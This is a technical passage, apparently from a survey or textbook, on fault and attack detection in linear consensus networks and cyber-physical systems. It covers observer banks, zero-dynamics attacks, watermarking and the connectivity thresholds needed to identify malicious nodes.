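Node 1 measures w directly and can check it against this rule. The rule contains neither x_3 nor u_3, so the resulting residual is unaffected by node 3, even though no undelayed observer of the full state has this property.

Massoumnia and colleagues turn this into an exact test. Let b be the direction in which the suspect pushes the state. Let S* be the smallest "unobservability subspace" that contains the directions of all the ignored nodes. An unobservability subspace is a set of states that leave no trace in the residual, for some choice of observer gain and some combination of the measurements. A linear filter that senses the suspect and ignores the others exists if and only if

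S* ∩ span(b) = {0}

In words, hiding the ignored nodes also hides some other states, and the suspect's push must not be among them.

A residual that ignores node 3 must not respond to the direction (0, 0, 1, 0). Node 1 does not measure this direction, so no observer gain can correct for it, and the residual must also ignore its effect one step later, which is proportional to (0, 1, 1, 1). No further directions are needed, so S* consists of all combinations of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). S* does not contain node 2's direction, (0, 1, 0, 0), or node 4's, so the residual can respond to either node alone. But S* does contain (0, 1, 0, 1), so the residual does not respond when nodes 2 and 4 add equal amounts.

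### Dedicated and generalised schemes

The safest code from the previous section, with one residual for each suspect, is called a dedicated scheme. It can handle simultaneous faults, but with p suspects each filter must be insensitive to p − 1 inputs. Chen warns that these residuals are hard to design in practice and that, even where they exist, there is normally no freedom left to make them robust to model errors.

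According to Massoumnia and colleagues, a dedicated scheme with one input per suspect exists exactly when the system is left-invertible, meaning that from a known initial state two different inputs always give different outputs. For matrices with arbitrary entries, this almost always holds if the suspects outnumber neither the measurements nor the states. The ring has three suspects, three measurements and four states, but the zeros in A prevent it from being left-invertible. Node 3 influences node 1 only through nodes 2 and 4, so a residual that is insensitive to both of them is also insensitive to node 3.

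The failure is easy to overlook because an unknown-input observer that is insensitive to inputs at nodes 2 and 4 does exist, but its residual stays at zero whatever node 3 does. Chen's check for whether a fault in direction b reaches the residual requires Tb to be nonzero, and node 3 passes it. That check is sufficient only when the pair (C, TA) is observable. The pair is not observable here, because without the rules of nodes 2 and 4, nothing left in the observer connects x_3 to a measurement.

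A generalised scheme places looser requirements on each filter, which leaves more freedom to suppress noise. Each residual is insensitive to one node's misbehaviour and sensitive to that of all the others. The operator blames node i when the residual insensitive to node i stays below its threshold and every other residual exceeds its own. This rule works only if one node misbehaves at a time. Chen defends the restriction by arguing that two faults rarely occur together, which is a reasonable assumption for worn parts but a poor one for attackers, who can coordinate.

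For the ring, the three parity checks of the previous section form a generalised set. Node 1 first infers node 3's value in two ways:

s_2(t) = 3x_2(t+1) − x_1(t) − x_2(t) = x_3(t) + 3u_2(t)

s_4(t) = 3x_4(t+1) − x_1(t) − x_4(t) = x_3(t) + 3u_4(t)

It then compares the two results with each other, and each of them with node 3's rule:

q_24(t) = s_2(t) − s_4(t)

q_23(t) = s_2(t+1) − (x_2(t) + x_4(t) + s_2(t))/3

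q_34(t) = s_4(t+1) − (x_2(t) + x_4(t) + s_4(t))/3

Substituting the expressions for s_2 and s_4 gives the results tabulated in the previous section: q_24 ignores node 3, q_23 ignores node 4, and q_34 ignores node 2. The formula for q_23 does contain x_4(t), but only as the value that node 3 received and used, and it makes no difference how node 4 arrived at that value. (This relies on node 4 sending the same number to nodes 1 and 3.)

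The table shows what each single fault leaves behind if the node adds a constant amount c at every step.

| Misbehaving node | q_24 (ignores node 3) | q_23 (ignores node 4) | q_34 (ignores node 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3c | 2c | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | c | c |
| 4 | −3c | 0 | 2c |

Suppose node 3 starts at 9, the others start at 0, and node 2 adds 1 at every step. At step 1, node 1 receives 4 from node 2 and 3 from node 4. It infers x_3(0) = 12 from node 2's value and x_3(0) = 9 from node 4's, so q_24 = 3. If only one node is misbehaving, this rules out node 3. At step 2, node 1 receives 3.33 and 2, which give q_23 = 2 and q_34 = 0, so it identifies node 2 as the misbehaving node.

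For the ring, the Luenberger observer of the previous section can replace three separate filters. Its residual r_4 does not depend on node 2's misbehaviour, r_2 does not depend on node 4's, and the difference between the two does not depend on node 3's. This works because node 1 measures the states of both its neighbours, so their misbehaviour never corrupts its estimate of x_3.

Massoumnia and colleagues also describe a compromise between the two schemes. The designer ranks the suspects, and each residual responds to its own suspect, is unaffected by those of lower rank, and may respond to those of higher rank. If several nodes fail at once, the operator can still identify the highest-ranked of them. A single filter with n states is enough, whereas a dedicated scheme usually needs several. But the residual for the top-ranked suspect must still be unaffected by all the others, which is impossible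 in the ring.

The designer can treat model errors as further inputs to ignore, but this leaves fewer measurements for telling the suspects apart. Chen did this for a simulated chemical reactor with four states and three measurements, treating the nonlinear reaction rate as an input to ignore. One observer also ignored the coolant input, and the other also ignored the concentration and temperature of the feed. In a ten-hour run with faults starting at four hours, a 2% error in the coolant input and errors of up to 20% in the feed inputs each disturbed the correct residual.

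Chen did not try to tell faults in the two feed inputs apart, because they have similar consequences. It would also have been impossible with this model, because the reaction term pushes the state in a direction that is a combination of the two feed directions. An observer that is unaffected by the reaction term and one feed input must therefore also be unaffected by the other.

### When several nodes may misbehave together

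If up to k nodes may misbehave together, a bank must cover sets of nodes. In the Complete Identification algorithm of Pasqualetti and colleagues, the observing node lists all C(n−1, k+1) sets of k+1 other nodes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For each set, it builds a dedicated group of k+1 residuals, each of which responds to only one member of the set.

Suppose exactly k nodes misbehave. Some of the sets contain all k of them and one normal node. In such a set, the misbehaving nodes don't affect the normal node's residual, so it converges to zero and the algorithm rules that node out. Every normal node appears in one of these sets, so the algorithm rules them all out, leaving only the misbehaving nodes. The filters can be deadbeat, in which case identification takes a fixed number of steps.

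In the ring with k = 1, the sets are the pairs {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. They need six residuals, but three parity checks are enough because each can be used in two pairs. For instance, q_24 responds to node 2 in the pair {2, 3} and to node 4 in the pair {3, 4}. Larger banks can share filters in the same way if a filter that ignores k nodes responds to all the others. There are C(n−1, k) sets of nodes to ignore, which may be why the paper's remark on computational load gives this smaller number. The table shows both counts.

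| Nodes in the network | Misbehaving nodes, k | Sets of k+1 suspects | Residuals without sharing | Filters with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 171 | 342 | 19 |
| 20 | 2 | 969 | 2,907 | 171 |
| 20 | 3 | 3,876 | 15,504 | 969 |
| 100 | 3 | 3,764,376 | 15,057,504 | 156,849 |

Every well-behaved node has to run such a bank and update it after each round of messages. It must also know all of A and an upper limit on the number of misbehaving nodes, and the network must be well enough connected for the filters to exist. Pasqualetti and colleagues concede that the computation may exceed what the nodes can do as the network grows. Sharing filters helps a great deal, but the bank for three misbehaving nodes among a hundred still has more than 150,000 filters. Exact identification with a full bank is realistic only for small networks or very few suspects, which is one reason to use local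 models.

Some banks compare state estimates instead of testing residuals. In *An Unknown Input Multi-Observer Approach for Estimation, Attack Isolation, and Control*, Yang, Murguia and colleagues study a machine whose actuators may receive false commands of any size. Their example has three actuators and two measurements, so no observer can be insensitive to false commands on all three. They build six observers, one for each actuator and one for each pair.

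When actuator 1 is under attack, the three observers that ignore it, alone or with another actuator, all converge to the true state and therefore agree. The method finds the estimates that agree best, uses them to reconstruct the attack and switches off the actuator responsible. This is guaranteed to work if the attacker controls fewer than half of the actuators and never switches to a different set. The example machine is unstable without control, so switching off every actuator would be unsafe. Yang and colleagues prove that the state still converges to zero if a suitable controller exists for whichever actuators remain in use.

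### A bank on each robot in a platoon

A network can avoid the large bank if each node looks only for faults in its own equipment. Kurniawan and Marton (2021), in *Sensor Faults Isolation in Networked Control Systems*, tested this in a simulation of five robots following one another in a line. Each follower's states are its position, speed and distance from the robot in front. It has four measurements: position and speed from GPS, speed from a wheel sensor, and distance from radar. It also receives the position of the robot in front by radio.

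A sensor fault on one robot upsets that robot's controller, and the false position it transmits then disturbs the robot behind. Kurniawan and Marton therefore treat whatever arrives through the network as an unknown input and design every observer in a robot's bank to be unaffected by it. Each observer also leaves out one measurement, so its residual is insensitive to a fault in that measurement. This generalised scheme for sensors depends on redundancy, since the remaining measurements must still satisfy the rank condition. The robots have this redundancy because they measure speed twice and can also calculate the distance to the robot in front from the two positions.

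Kurniawan and Marton set each threshold by multiplying the largest expected noise by the highest gain from noise to residual at any frequency. This covers steady sine-wave noise, but other noise of the same maximum size can in principle produce a larger residual, so the threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't rule them out. A robot declares sensor i faulty when residual i is below its threshold and all the other residuals are above theirs.

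In the simulation, the banks identified single faulty sensors despite faults spreading through the network. They cannot identify simultaneous faults on the same robot. The size of each bank depends on the number of measurements per robot, not the length of the platoon, so the method scales much better than a search over sets of nodes. But it relies on every robot to diagnose itself honestly. If an attacker makes a robot transmit false positions, the bank on the robot behind ignores the false data and does not identify the sender.

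## Misbehaviour that no detector can see or attribute

In the four-node ring, nodes 2 and 4 acting together could mislead every detector described so far, and a better detector would not have stopped them. A detector reaches its verdict from measurements alone, so if misbehaviour produces exactly the measurements that a healthy network could have produced, no detector can raise an alarm in one case and stay silent in the other. This argument can be used to prove limits that apply to all detectors.

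### Undetectable inputs and zero dynamics

Write y(x_0, u, t) for what the observing node measures at step t when the network starts in state x_0 and the misbehaving nodes add the input u. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a nonzero input u_K undetectable if there are two starting states x_a and x_b such that

y(x_a, u_K, t) = y(x_b, 0, t) for every t

The network starts in state x_a and some of its nodes misbehave, but the observing node receives what it would have received from a healthy network that started in state x_b.

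In a linear network the effects of the starting state and of the input simply add up. Subtracting the right side of the equation from the left therefore gives

y(x_a − x_b, u_K, t) = 0 for every t

The converse also holds. If an input u_K keeps the measurements at zero from some starting state x_0, then adding any healthy run that starts at x_b gives y(x_0 + x_b, u_K, t) = y(x_b, 0, t). So the undetectable inputs are exactly those that keep the measurements at zero from some starting state. The hidden motions they produce are the zero dynamics of the network.

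In the previous section, nodes 2 and 4 of the ring hid node 3's starting value of 9 from node 1. They can hide any amount δ of it by imagining a second node 3, which started δ lower and follows the averaging rule, and using its value in place of the real one. The gap between the real and the imaginary value starts at δ and shrinks to a third at each step, so each of the two nodes adds

u_2(t) = u_4(t) = −(δ/3)·3^(−t)

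Node 1 receives exactly what it would have received if node 3 had started δ lower. The two nodes' inputs sum to −δ over time, and the agreed value changes by a quarter of that, −δ/4, because the columns of the ring's matrix sum to 1. If node 3 starts at 9, the other nodes start at 0, and δ = 9, the network settles at 0 instead of 2.25.

Node 3 has its own starting value, 9, but it cannot detect the attack either. The values it receives from nodes 2 and 4 stay at 0, as they would in a healthy ring if node 1 had started at −9. Nodes 1 and 3 could expose the attack by comparing their starting values, but every message between them passes through node 2 or node 4.

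The attack has to begin at step 0. After one correct update from its neighbours, node 1 can compute x_3 and predict what they should send next, so it would detect any misbehaviour that started then. The size of the attack is also limited if node 1 has an approximate range for the starting values. If they all lie between 0 and 10, nodes 2 and 4 cannot hide more than 10, and the agreed value cannot move by more than 2.5.

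### Testing for an invariant zero

Checking every possible input is impossible, but a matrix calculation does the same job. Look for a hidden motion that is multiplied by the same number z at each step, so that x(t) = z^t x_0 and u_K(t) = z^t g. Substituting this into the network's equations gives

(zI − A) x_0 = B_K g

C x_0 = 0

A number z is an invariant zero if these equations have a solution with x_0 ≠ 0. Equivalently, the matrix that the previous section used to test for unstable zeros, with B_K in place of E, has linearly dependent columns at z. Such a matrix, whose entries depend on z, is called a matrix pencil. In an observable network g cannot be zero, because if it were, we could determine x_0 from the measurements. Every invariant zero of an observable network therefore has a corresponding undetectable input.

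The test also finds every case in which misbehaviour can stay hidden. Let V be the set of all states from which some input keeps the measurements at zero forever. V is a linear subspace. From any state in V, a suitable input keeps the state in V, and we can choose that input as a linear function of the state, u_K = Fx. The matrix A + B_K F then maps V into itself, so if V contains a nonzero state, the matrix has an eigenvector x_0 in V. The corresponding eigenvalue is an invariant zero, with g = F x_0. If V contains only the zero state, misbehaviour can stay hidden only if the network remains at zero, which requires a zero input.

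For node 1 in the ring, C x_0 = 0 means that x_0 is a multiple of (0, 0, 1, 0). The left side of the first equation is then

(0, −1/3, z − 1/3, −1/3)

If nodes 2 and 4 misbehave, B_K g can be nonzero only in its second and fourth entries. Its third entry must be zero, so z = 1/3 and both entries of g are −1/3. This is the attack above with δ = 1. No other pair works; nodes 2 and 3, for example, cannot produce the −1/3 in the fourth entry. Therefore no single node can misbehave undetected by node 1 either.

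If nodes 2, 3 and 4 all misbehave, the equations have a solution for every z, with z − 1/3 as node 3's entry in g. Node 3 can then misbehave in any way while the other two cancel the effect. The system is not left-invertible in this case, which is more serious than an isolated zero because the attack works even if node 1 knows all the starting values. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, call such attacks perfectly undetectable. They rate each component of a system by its security index, the smallest number of components an attacker must control to carry out a perfectly undetectable attack that uses that component. If node 1's measurements are protected, nodes 2, 3 and 4 each have an index of 3.

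Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a single misbehaving node in a consensus network can always be detected if the starting state is known, because any two different inputs by that node eventually give different measurements at every observing node. If a team of vehicles is already moving at a common velocity, one member cannot change that velocity without being detected.

### Why identification halves the number

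Detection compares misbehaviour with normal operation, whereas identification compares it with misbehaviour by others. An input by a set K is unidentifiable if some different set R, no larger than K, could have produced the same measurements:

y(x_K, u_K, t) = y(x_R, u_R, t) for every t

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) show in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a set of at most k nodes can misbehave unidentifiably exactly when some set of at most 2k nodes can misbehave undetectably.

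To prove it, we again subtract the right side from the left. The difference is a run in which K adds u_K, R adds −u_R, and the measurements stay at zero. The combined input is not zero, because K and R are different sets and each of their members misbehaves at some time. So the nodes in K and R, at most 2k in total, have an undetectable input.

For the converse, take an undetectable input by at most 2k nodes and split the nodes into two groups of at most k. Call the groups' inputs v_1 and v_2, and let x_0 be the starting state of the hidden motion. Then

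y(x_0, v_1, t) = y(0, −v_2, t)

because the two sides differ by the hidden motion, which leaves no trace. The observing node cannot tell whether the first group added v_1 or the second group added −v_2.

In the ring, the pair {2, 4} has an undetectable input, so node 1 can't always tell node 2's misbehaviour from node 4's. If node 2 adds c·3^(−t), node 1 receives the same values as if node 4 had added −c·3^(−t) and node 3 had started 3c higher. The table shows both cases for c = 3, with every node starting at 0 except node 3 in the last column.

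| Step | x_1 | x_2 | x_4 | x_3 if node 2 adds 3·3^(−t) | x_3 if node 4 subtracts 3·3^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |

Node 1 detects the misbehaviour at step 1, when its two neighbours send different values although they started equal and should have received the same inputs. But it never identifies which of them is misbehaving. It cannot correct the result either, because the network settles at 1.125 in both cases, while the true average of the starting values is 0 in one and 2.25 in the other.

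If node 2 is misbehaving, node 4 can identify it, because node 2 is opposite node 4 and the pairs that node 4 has to rule out have no hidden inputs. This is of little use to node 1, because node 4 would also report node 2 if node 4 itself were misbehaving.

The 2k rule requires a finite but large number of checks. In a network of 100 nodes with up to three misbehaving nodes, the designer has to rule out invariant zeros for about 1.1 billion sets of six other nodes for each observing node. For almost all choices of weights, the designer can get the answer much faster from the network's connectivity.

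### How much harm a hidden input can do

With a zero of 1/3, the inputs decay, which limits the damage. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that exponentially decaying inputs can change the agreed value of a consensus network only by a bounded amount. If the columns of A also sum to 1, the effect of an input of a given size is inversely proportional to the number of nodes.

Averaging does not guarantee such harmless zeros. In one consensus network that Pasqualetti and colleagues construct, two malicious nodes give rise to invariant zeros of 0, 2 and −2, so the nodes can drive a hidden motion that doubles at every step. By the result in the previous section, the observing node cannot be directly observing both of them.

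A growing motion also frees the attackers from having to start at step 0. In principle the network must begin in the right state x_0, and *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, a study of attacks on control systems, notes that the attack is perfectly hidden only then. But suppose the attackers start with an input of ε z^t g while the network is in its normal state. By linearity, the measurements differ from normal by

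−ε C A^t x_0

which never exceeds ε times the largest entry of x_0, because averaging cannot enlarge it. The hidden motion meanwhile grows as z^t. With z = 2 and ε = 0.001, it is over a thousand times the size of x_0 after 20 steps, while noise in the measurements can easily cover the trace. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) shows that an attack with |z| > 1 brings the system to an unsafe state unless every multiple of x_0 is safe.

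Whether the zeros are stable can depend on what the monitor measures. Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated a small power grid with three generators, in which an attacker manipulates two buses, the junctions where lines and loads meet. If the monitor measures only the angle and frequency of generator 1, the attacker can make the other two generators unstable while generator 1 runs normally. If it measures the angle of generator 1 and the voltage angle at a third bus, four zeros remain, all with negative real parts, so in continuous time the hidden motions die out. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar effect in the steering of a single car. If the output is the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis), the hidden sideways motion is always stable. If the output is sideways acceleration, the stability of that motion depends on how stiff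 the front and rear tyres are and where the car's centre of gravity lies.

According to *Zero-dynamics Attack, Variations, and Countermeasures* (2021), a system without unstable zeros can still be at risk, because sampling its output at separate moments can create them. An attacker can then keep the output at zero at every sampling moment while the state grows. *Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks* (2024) describes another attack, which uses spare actuators so that one input cancels the visible effect of another, much as nodes 2 and 4 can cover for node 3.

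### What a monitor gains by using the dynamics

Pasqualetti and colleagues sort detectors into three classes. A static monitor checks whether the measurements taken at one moment are consistent with one another. A dynamic monitor also uses the update rule to compare measurements across time. An active monitor does the same and adds a test signal to the system.

A static monitor cannot detect a node that changes its update, because the resulting state is still a possible one. It can detect only false measurements, and only when no state could produce them. In the ring it would detect nothing, because node 1 measures three separate values and any three numbers match some possible state.

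Power grids long relied on static monitors because the links to the control centre were too slow for continuous measurements and good dynamic models were hard to obtain. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) compares static and dynamic monitors on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test model of a grid. The control centre measures the power entering or leaving every bus, the power flowing along every line, and the rotor angle of one generator. The attacker can falsify every measurement except the rotor angle, but does not interfere with the grid itself.

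An attacker can defeat the static monitor by falsifying only four measurements. Each power measurement depends on only a few of the grid's angles, so the attacker can make the grid appear to be in a different state by changing only the few readings that would differ in that state. The attacker cannot defeat a dynamic monitor this way, however many measurements are falsified, because the history of the trusted rotor angle determines the state of the whole grid. The monitor can therefore calculate what every other sensor should read and subtract that from the actual reading to find the falsification.

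This result depends heavily on the one trusted sensor, which Pasqualetti and colleagues assume is protected by costly security measures. It also assumes an exact model without noise. With real sensors, an estimate of the whole grid from a single angle would probably be poor, and small falsifications would go unnoticed. An attacker who can also act on the grid has more options. In a simulated water network, Pasqualetti and colleagues show how a thief could take water from a reservoir without being detected, by falsifying one pressure sensor's readings and adjusting one pump to restore the pressure elsewhere.

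A dynamic monitor can also miss inputs that are detectable in theory. If the starting state is unknown, the monitor's residual takes time to settle, and an input that fades at least as fast can be mistaken for part of this transient. A filter that converges in a fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

### Probing signals and replayed measurements

An active monitor seems to have an advantage, because the attacker does not know its test signal w. But in a linear system, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove, the signal makes no difference to which inputs are undetectable. The measurements are the sum

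y(x_0, u, t) + (response to w)

and the monitor already knows the second part. Subtracting it leaves the same measurements as before. If node 1 in the ring added random numbers to its own value, nodes 2 and 4 would respond to them exactly as the rule requires and add their −(δ/3)·3^(−t) on top. The attackers do not even need to know that node 1 is testing them.

A secret random test signal, called a watermark, exposes replay attacks, in which the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while tampering with the machine. The recording contains the system's response to old test signals but lacks its response to the current one.

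A simple example is a machine whose measurement equals the previous command plus noise with variance 1. The operator adds a random number of variance U, the watermark, to every command and subtracts it again from the measurement. In normal operation, this leaves a residual containing only the noise. During a replay, the measurement contains an old random number, so subtracting the current one leaves a residual with variance 1 + 2U. With U = 0.5, a test set for 1% false alarms raises an alarm at about 7% of steps. With U = 4, this rises to about 39%, but the watermark also makes the variance of the machine's output five times as large.

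Much of the research therefore looks for the best trade-off between control and detection. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns an unknown system's parameters while it runs and converges to the optimal watermark. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together and chooses which inputs should carry the watermark. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermark design to nonlinear systems, where the watermark's effect on the residual is harder to calculate.

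Replay attacks require no knowledge of the system model. An attacker who knows the model can simulate the effect of their own tampering and subtract only that from the sensor readings. This leaves the response to the watermark intact, and Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that the measurements then have exactly the same statistics as in normal operation. Watermarking is therefore useful against an intruder who can copy data but does not know the model.

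### Changing the dynamics

A hidden input has to match the system's zeros, so a defender can try to change them. *Zero-dynamics Attack, Variations, and Countermeasures* describes how to move unstable zeros into the stable region by changing how the computer samples the output or holds its commands between samples. Attackers can still hide their inputs, but those inputs do much less harm. Redesigning the feedback controller does not help, because feedback does not change invariant zeros.

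Another approach is to change the system in ways the attacker cannot predict. Suppose nodes 2 and 4 in the ring have fixed their inputs in advance to hide node 3's starting value of 9, and node 3 secretly raises its own weight from 1/3 to 1/2 when it computes its value for step 3. That value becomes 0.5 instead of 0.33, so the planned inputs no longer cancel it, and at step 4 node 1 receives 0.056 from each neighbour instead of 0.

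The defence fails if nodes 2 and 4 adapt, because they see node 3's value at every step and can usually work out a single changed weight from it straight away. To prevent this, node 3 would have to keep changing several weights at random, and node 1 would have to know them all.

Griffioen and colleagues generate such changes from a secret number that works like an encryption key. In their simplest design, the machine switches between several modes, which may make it perform worse. They therefore also propose keeping the machine's controller as it is and attaching an extra subsystem, such as an electrical circuit with variable resistors, that responds to the machine but does not affect it. Tampering with the machine disturbs the subsystem too, and the attacker cannot fake the subsystem's measurements without knowing its current parameters.

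Switching a network's links is less effective at exposing an attack if the attacker knows when the switches will happen. Mao, Jafarnejadsani and colleagues (2019), in *Detectability of Intermittent Zero-Dynamics Attack in Networked Control Systems*, study an attacker who pauses before each switch and resumes afterwards with an input that fits the new network. They derive conditions on the set of networks and on the monitored nodes under which the defender can still detect the attack.

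### How much an attacker needs to know

A common objection to this theory is that nobody knows a real system exactly. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* states that a zero-dynamics attack requires perfect knowledge of the plant, the machine or process under control. A small error in z or g leaves a trace in the measurements, and that trace may grow if the hidden motion is growing.

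The objection is weaker in a network. Nodes 2 and 4 need only their own rules and node 3's, because they only replace node 3 with an imaginary one. They also receive node 3's real value at every step, so they can correct their inputs.

Attackers can use the same idea against a single machine. *When Adversary Encounters Uncertain Cyber-physical Systems* (Park, Shim and colleagues) introduced a robust zero-dynamics attack that needs only an approximate model and access to the machine's input and output signals. A disturbance observer uses these signals to estimate how the real machine differs from the model, and the attack compensates for the difference. *Stealthy Adversaries Against Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2019) develops the attack for uncertain machines with unstable zeros. The attack isolates the machine's real hidden motion from the relation between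 input and output, so the controller no longer reacts to that motion. The output still changes slightly, so the attack is not strictly undetectable, but the attacker can choose in advance how small the change is and keep it below any threshold that allows for noise.

Shinohara and colleagues prove that the security index can be computed exactly from recorded inputs and outputs, without a model, if the record is long and varied enough and free of noise. They intend the method for operators who want to find their weakest components, but an attacker with the same recordings could presumably use it too.

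*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that zero-dynamics attacks stay hidden from any residual based on the output. A defender therefore needs another signal. Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi (2025), in *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior*, use the command that reaches the machine. They feed the machine's output into a simulated copy of the machine and its controller, and compare the copy's command with the real one. Under certain stability conditions, the difference goes to zero in normal operation and converges to the attacker's signal during an attack. A neural network then estimates that signal so that the system can subtract it. The method worked in simulations of four connected water tanks.

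The method assumes a trustworthy measurement of the command at the machine's input. A defender who has this measurement and knows what the controller sent could subtract one from the other without any model. In a consensus network, the corresponding signal is the amount that a misbehaving node adds to its own update, which its neighbours cannot measure directly.

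## How connected a network must be to identify malicious nodes

Nodes 2 and 4 can mislead node 1 in the four-node ring because all information about node 3 reaches node 1 through them. They form a vertex cut, a set of nodes whose removal splits the rest of the network into disconnected parts. A network's vertex connectivity, or simply connectivity, is the size of its smallest vertex cut. The ring has connectivity 2. A complete network, in which every node is linked to every other, has no vertex cut, and its connectivity is n − 1 by convention.

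By Menger's theorem, a network has a connectivity of at least c exactly when every pair of nodes is joined by c paths that share no intermediate nodes. Pirani and colleagues use this to explain why each additional malicious node requires two more paths. Suppose one node sends a value to another along such paths, and up to k nodes on the way may change it. With 2k paths, half the copies may be false, and the receiver cannot tell which half. One more path ensures that most copies are correct, so the receiver can accept the majority value.

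### Dolev's limit

Dolev's *The Byzantine Generals Strike Again* (1982) turned this into an exact limit. As Pasqualetti and colleagues summarise it, the well-behaved nodes can always reach agreement if and only if the number of malicious nodes is

- less than half the connectivity, and
- less than a third of the number of nodes.

The limit applies to every protocol. With one malicious node, the first condition requires a connectivity of 3 and therefore at least four nodes, which guarantees the second condition, that fewer than a third of the nodes are malicious. The second condition starts to matter with two malicious nodes. A complete network of six nodes has connectivity 5, which satisfies the first condition, but it fails the second because two is exactly a third of six.

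The second condition is needed because a malicious node may send different values to different neighbours. The neighbours can compare what they received, but other malicious nodes can send false reports. Pirani and colleagues point out that a node may receive another's value reliably and still be unable to determine what that node sent to everyone else. To determine this, it needs enough honest nodes to report what they received.

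If every node has to send the same value to all its neighbours, each neighbour already knows what the others received, and the second condition disappears. In a complete network, node 1 then sees every state, and if it knows the weights it can calculate each node's added input by subtraction:

u_j(t) = x_j(t+1) − A_j x(t)

where A_j is row j of A. A single well-behaved node can therefore identify up to n − 1 misbehaving nodes, as Pasqualetti and colleagues note. Over point-to-point links, the second condition still applies.

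### The thresholds for linear networks

For networks that update by weighted sums, Sundaram and Hadjicostis proved that if the connectivity is 2k or less, k malicious nodes can prevent some node from working out the others' starting values, whatever the weights and however long the network runs. If the connectivity is at least 2k + 1, every node can recover all the starting values within n steps, where n is the number of nodes, for almost any choice of weights, and they give a procedure for doing so. The journal version, *Distributed function calculation via linear iterative strategies* (2011), explicitly states the assumption that each node sends the same message to all its neighbors.

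Pasqualetti and colleagues proved the corresponding result for consensus networks and added thresholds for detection and for faulty nodes. The table's last four columns show, for each connectivity, the largest number of misbehaving nodes that every well-behaved node can handle.

| Task | Connectivity needed for k nodes | At 2 | At 3 | At 5 | At 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect misbehaviour | k + 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
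| Identify faulty nodes | k + 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Identify malicious nodes | 2k + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Meeting these thresholds requires many links, because every node needs at least as many neighbours as the required connectivity. If a node had fewer, removing them would cut it off from the rest of the network. If the vehicles in a platoon exchange values only with those directly in front and behind, the connectivity is 1, and a single malicious vehicle in the middle can go undetected. To identify up to three malicious vehicles, each vehicle would have to exchange values with the nearest seven in front and seven behind.

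### Below the threshold: an attack from a vertex cut

A vertex cut S separates the observing node and its side of the network from the nodes on the far side. If we list the near nodes first, then those in S and then the far nodes, the weight matrix has the form

```
A11  A12   0
A21  A22  A23
 0   A32  A33
```

The zeros are there because the near and far nodes have no direct links. Let the near nodes and S start at 0 and the far nodes at some other values v. The nodes in S add

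u_S(t) = −A23 x_far(t)

Under the averaging rule, the malicious nodes' next values would be A23 x_far(t). This input cancels that term and keeps them at 0. The near nodes receive only zeros, so they stay at 0 too. The observing node receives the same values as it would from a healthy network at rest, although the far nodes did not start at 0. Malicious nodes that form the smallest cut can therefore misbehave undetected, so detecting any k malicious nodes requires a connectivity of at least k + 1.

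In a consensus network this attack fades, as it did in the ring, because the far nodes' values shrink to zero. If one more node on the far side is malicious, the attack no longer has to fade, as when node 3 joined nodes 2 and 4.

For identification, suppose that the cut has at most 2k nodes, and split it into two groups, S1 and S2, with at most k nodes each. Two situations then give the observing node the same measurements:

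- The far nodes start at v. S2 follows the rule, while S1 cancels the effect of v on its own updates.
- The far nodes start at 0. S1 follows the rule, while S2 adds the effect that v would have had on it.

In both cases, the values of S1 are consistent with the far side starting at 0, and those of S2 with it starting at v. This is the tied vote described above. The construction works for any weights because it depends only on which matrix entries are zero.

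A cut also limits the identification of faulty nodes. Suppose the smallest cut has k nodes, and k faulty nodes are on the other side of it from the observing node. Their inputs affect the observing node only through the cut, and the nodes in the cut could have produced the same effect. The observing node therefore cannot determine with certainty that any input came from the faulty nodes, even if the input is random.

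### Above the threshold: recovering the starting values

Now suppose the connectivity is at least 2k + 1. The observing node stacks its measurements from n steps into one long list Y. If a set S of k nodes misbehaves, then

Y = O x(0) + M_S u_S

where O gives the effect of the starting values on the measurements, as in the parity checks, and M_S gives the effect of the inputs. The observing node can calculate O and M_S from the weights, but it doesn't know x(0), S or u_S. It therefore goes through the sets of k nodes until it finds a set R, starting values x̄ and inputs ū that reproduce Y. Subtracting the two expressions for Y gives

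O (x(0) − x̄) = M_R ū − M_S u_S

The right side is the effect of inputs from at most 2k nodes. Sundaram and Hadjicostis prove that, for almost any weights, no inputs from 2k nodes can have the same effect as a change in the starting values. Both sides must therefore be zero, so x̄ equals x(0).

The proof relies on the fact that, in a network with connectivity 2k + 1, any 2k nodes can be linked to the observing node's measurements by 2k paths that share no nodes, with at least one measurement left over. Roughly speaking, the separate paths prevent those nodes' inputs from merging into fewer signals, and the extra measurement reveals any change in the starting values that the inputs might otherwise hide.

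Once the observing node has the starting values x(0), it can calculate their average, even if the malicious nodes have steered the network's running values away from that average. It can also determine which nodes added what at each step, except for the last few steps, because the effects of those additions may not have reached the observing node yet.

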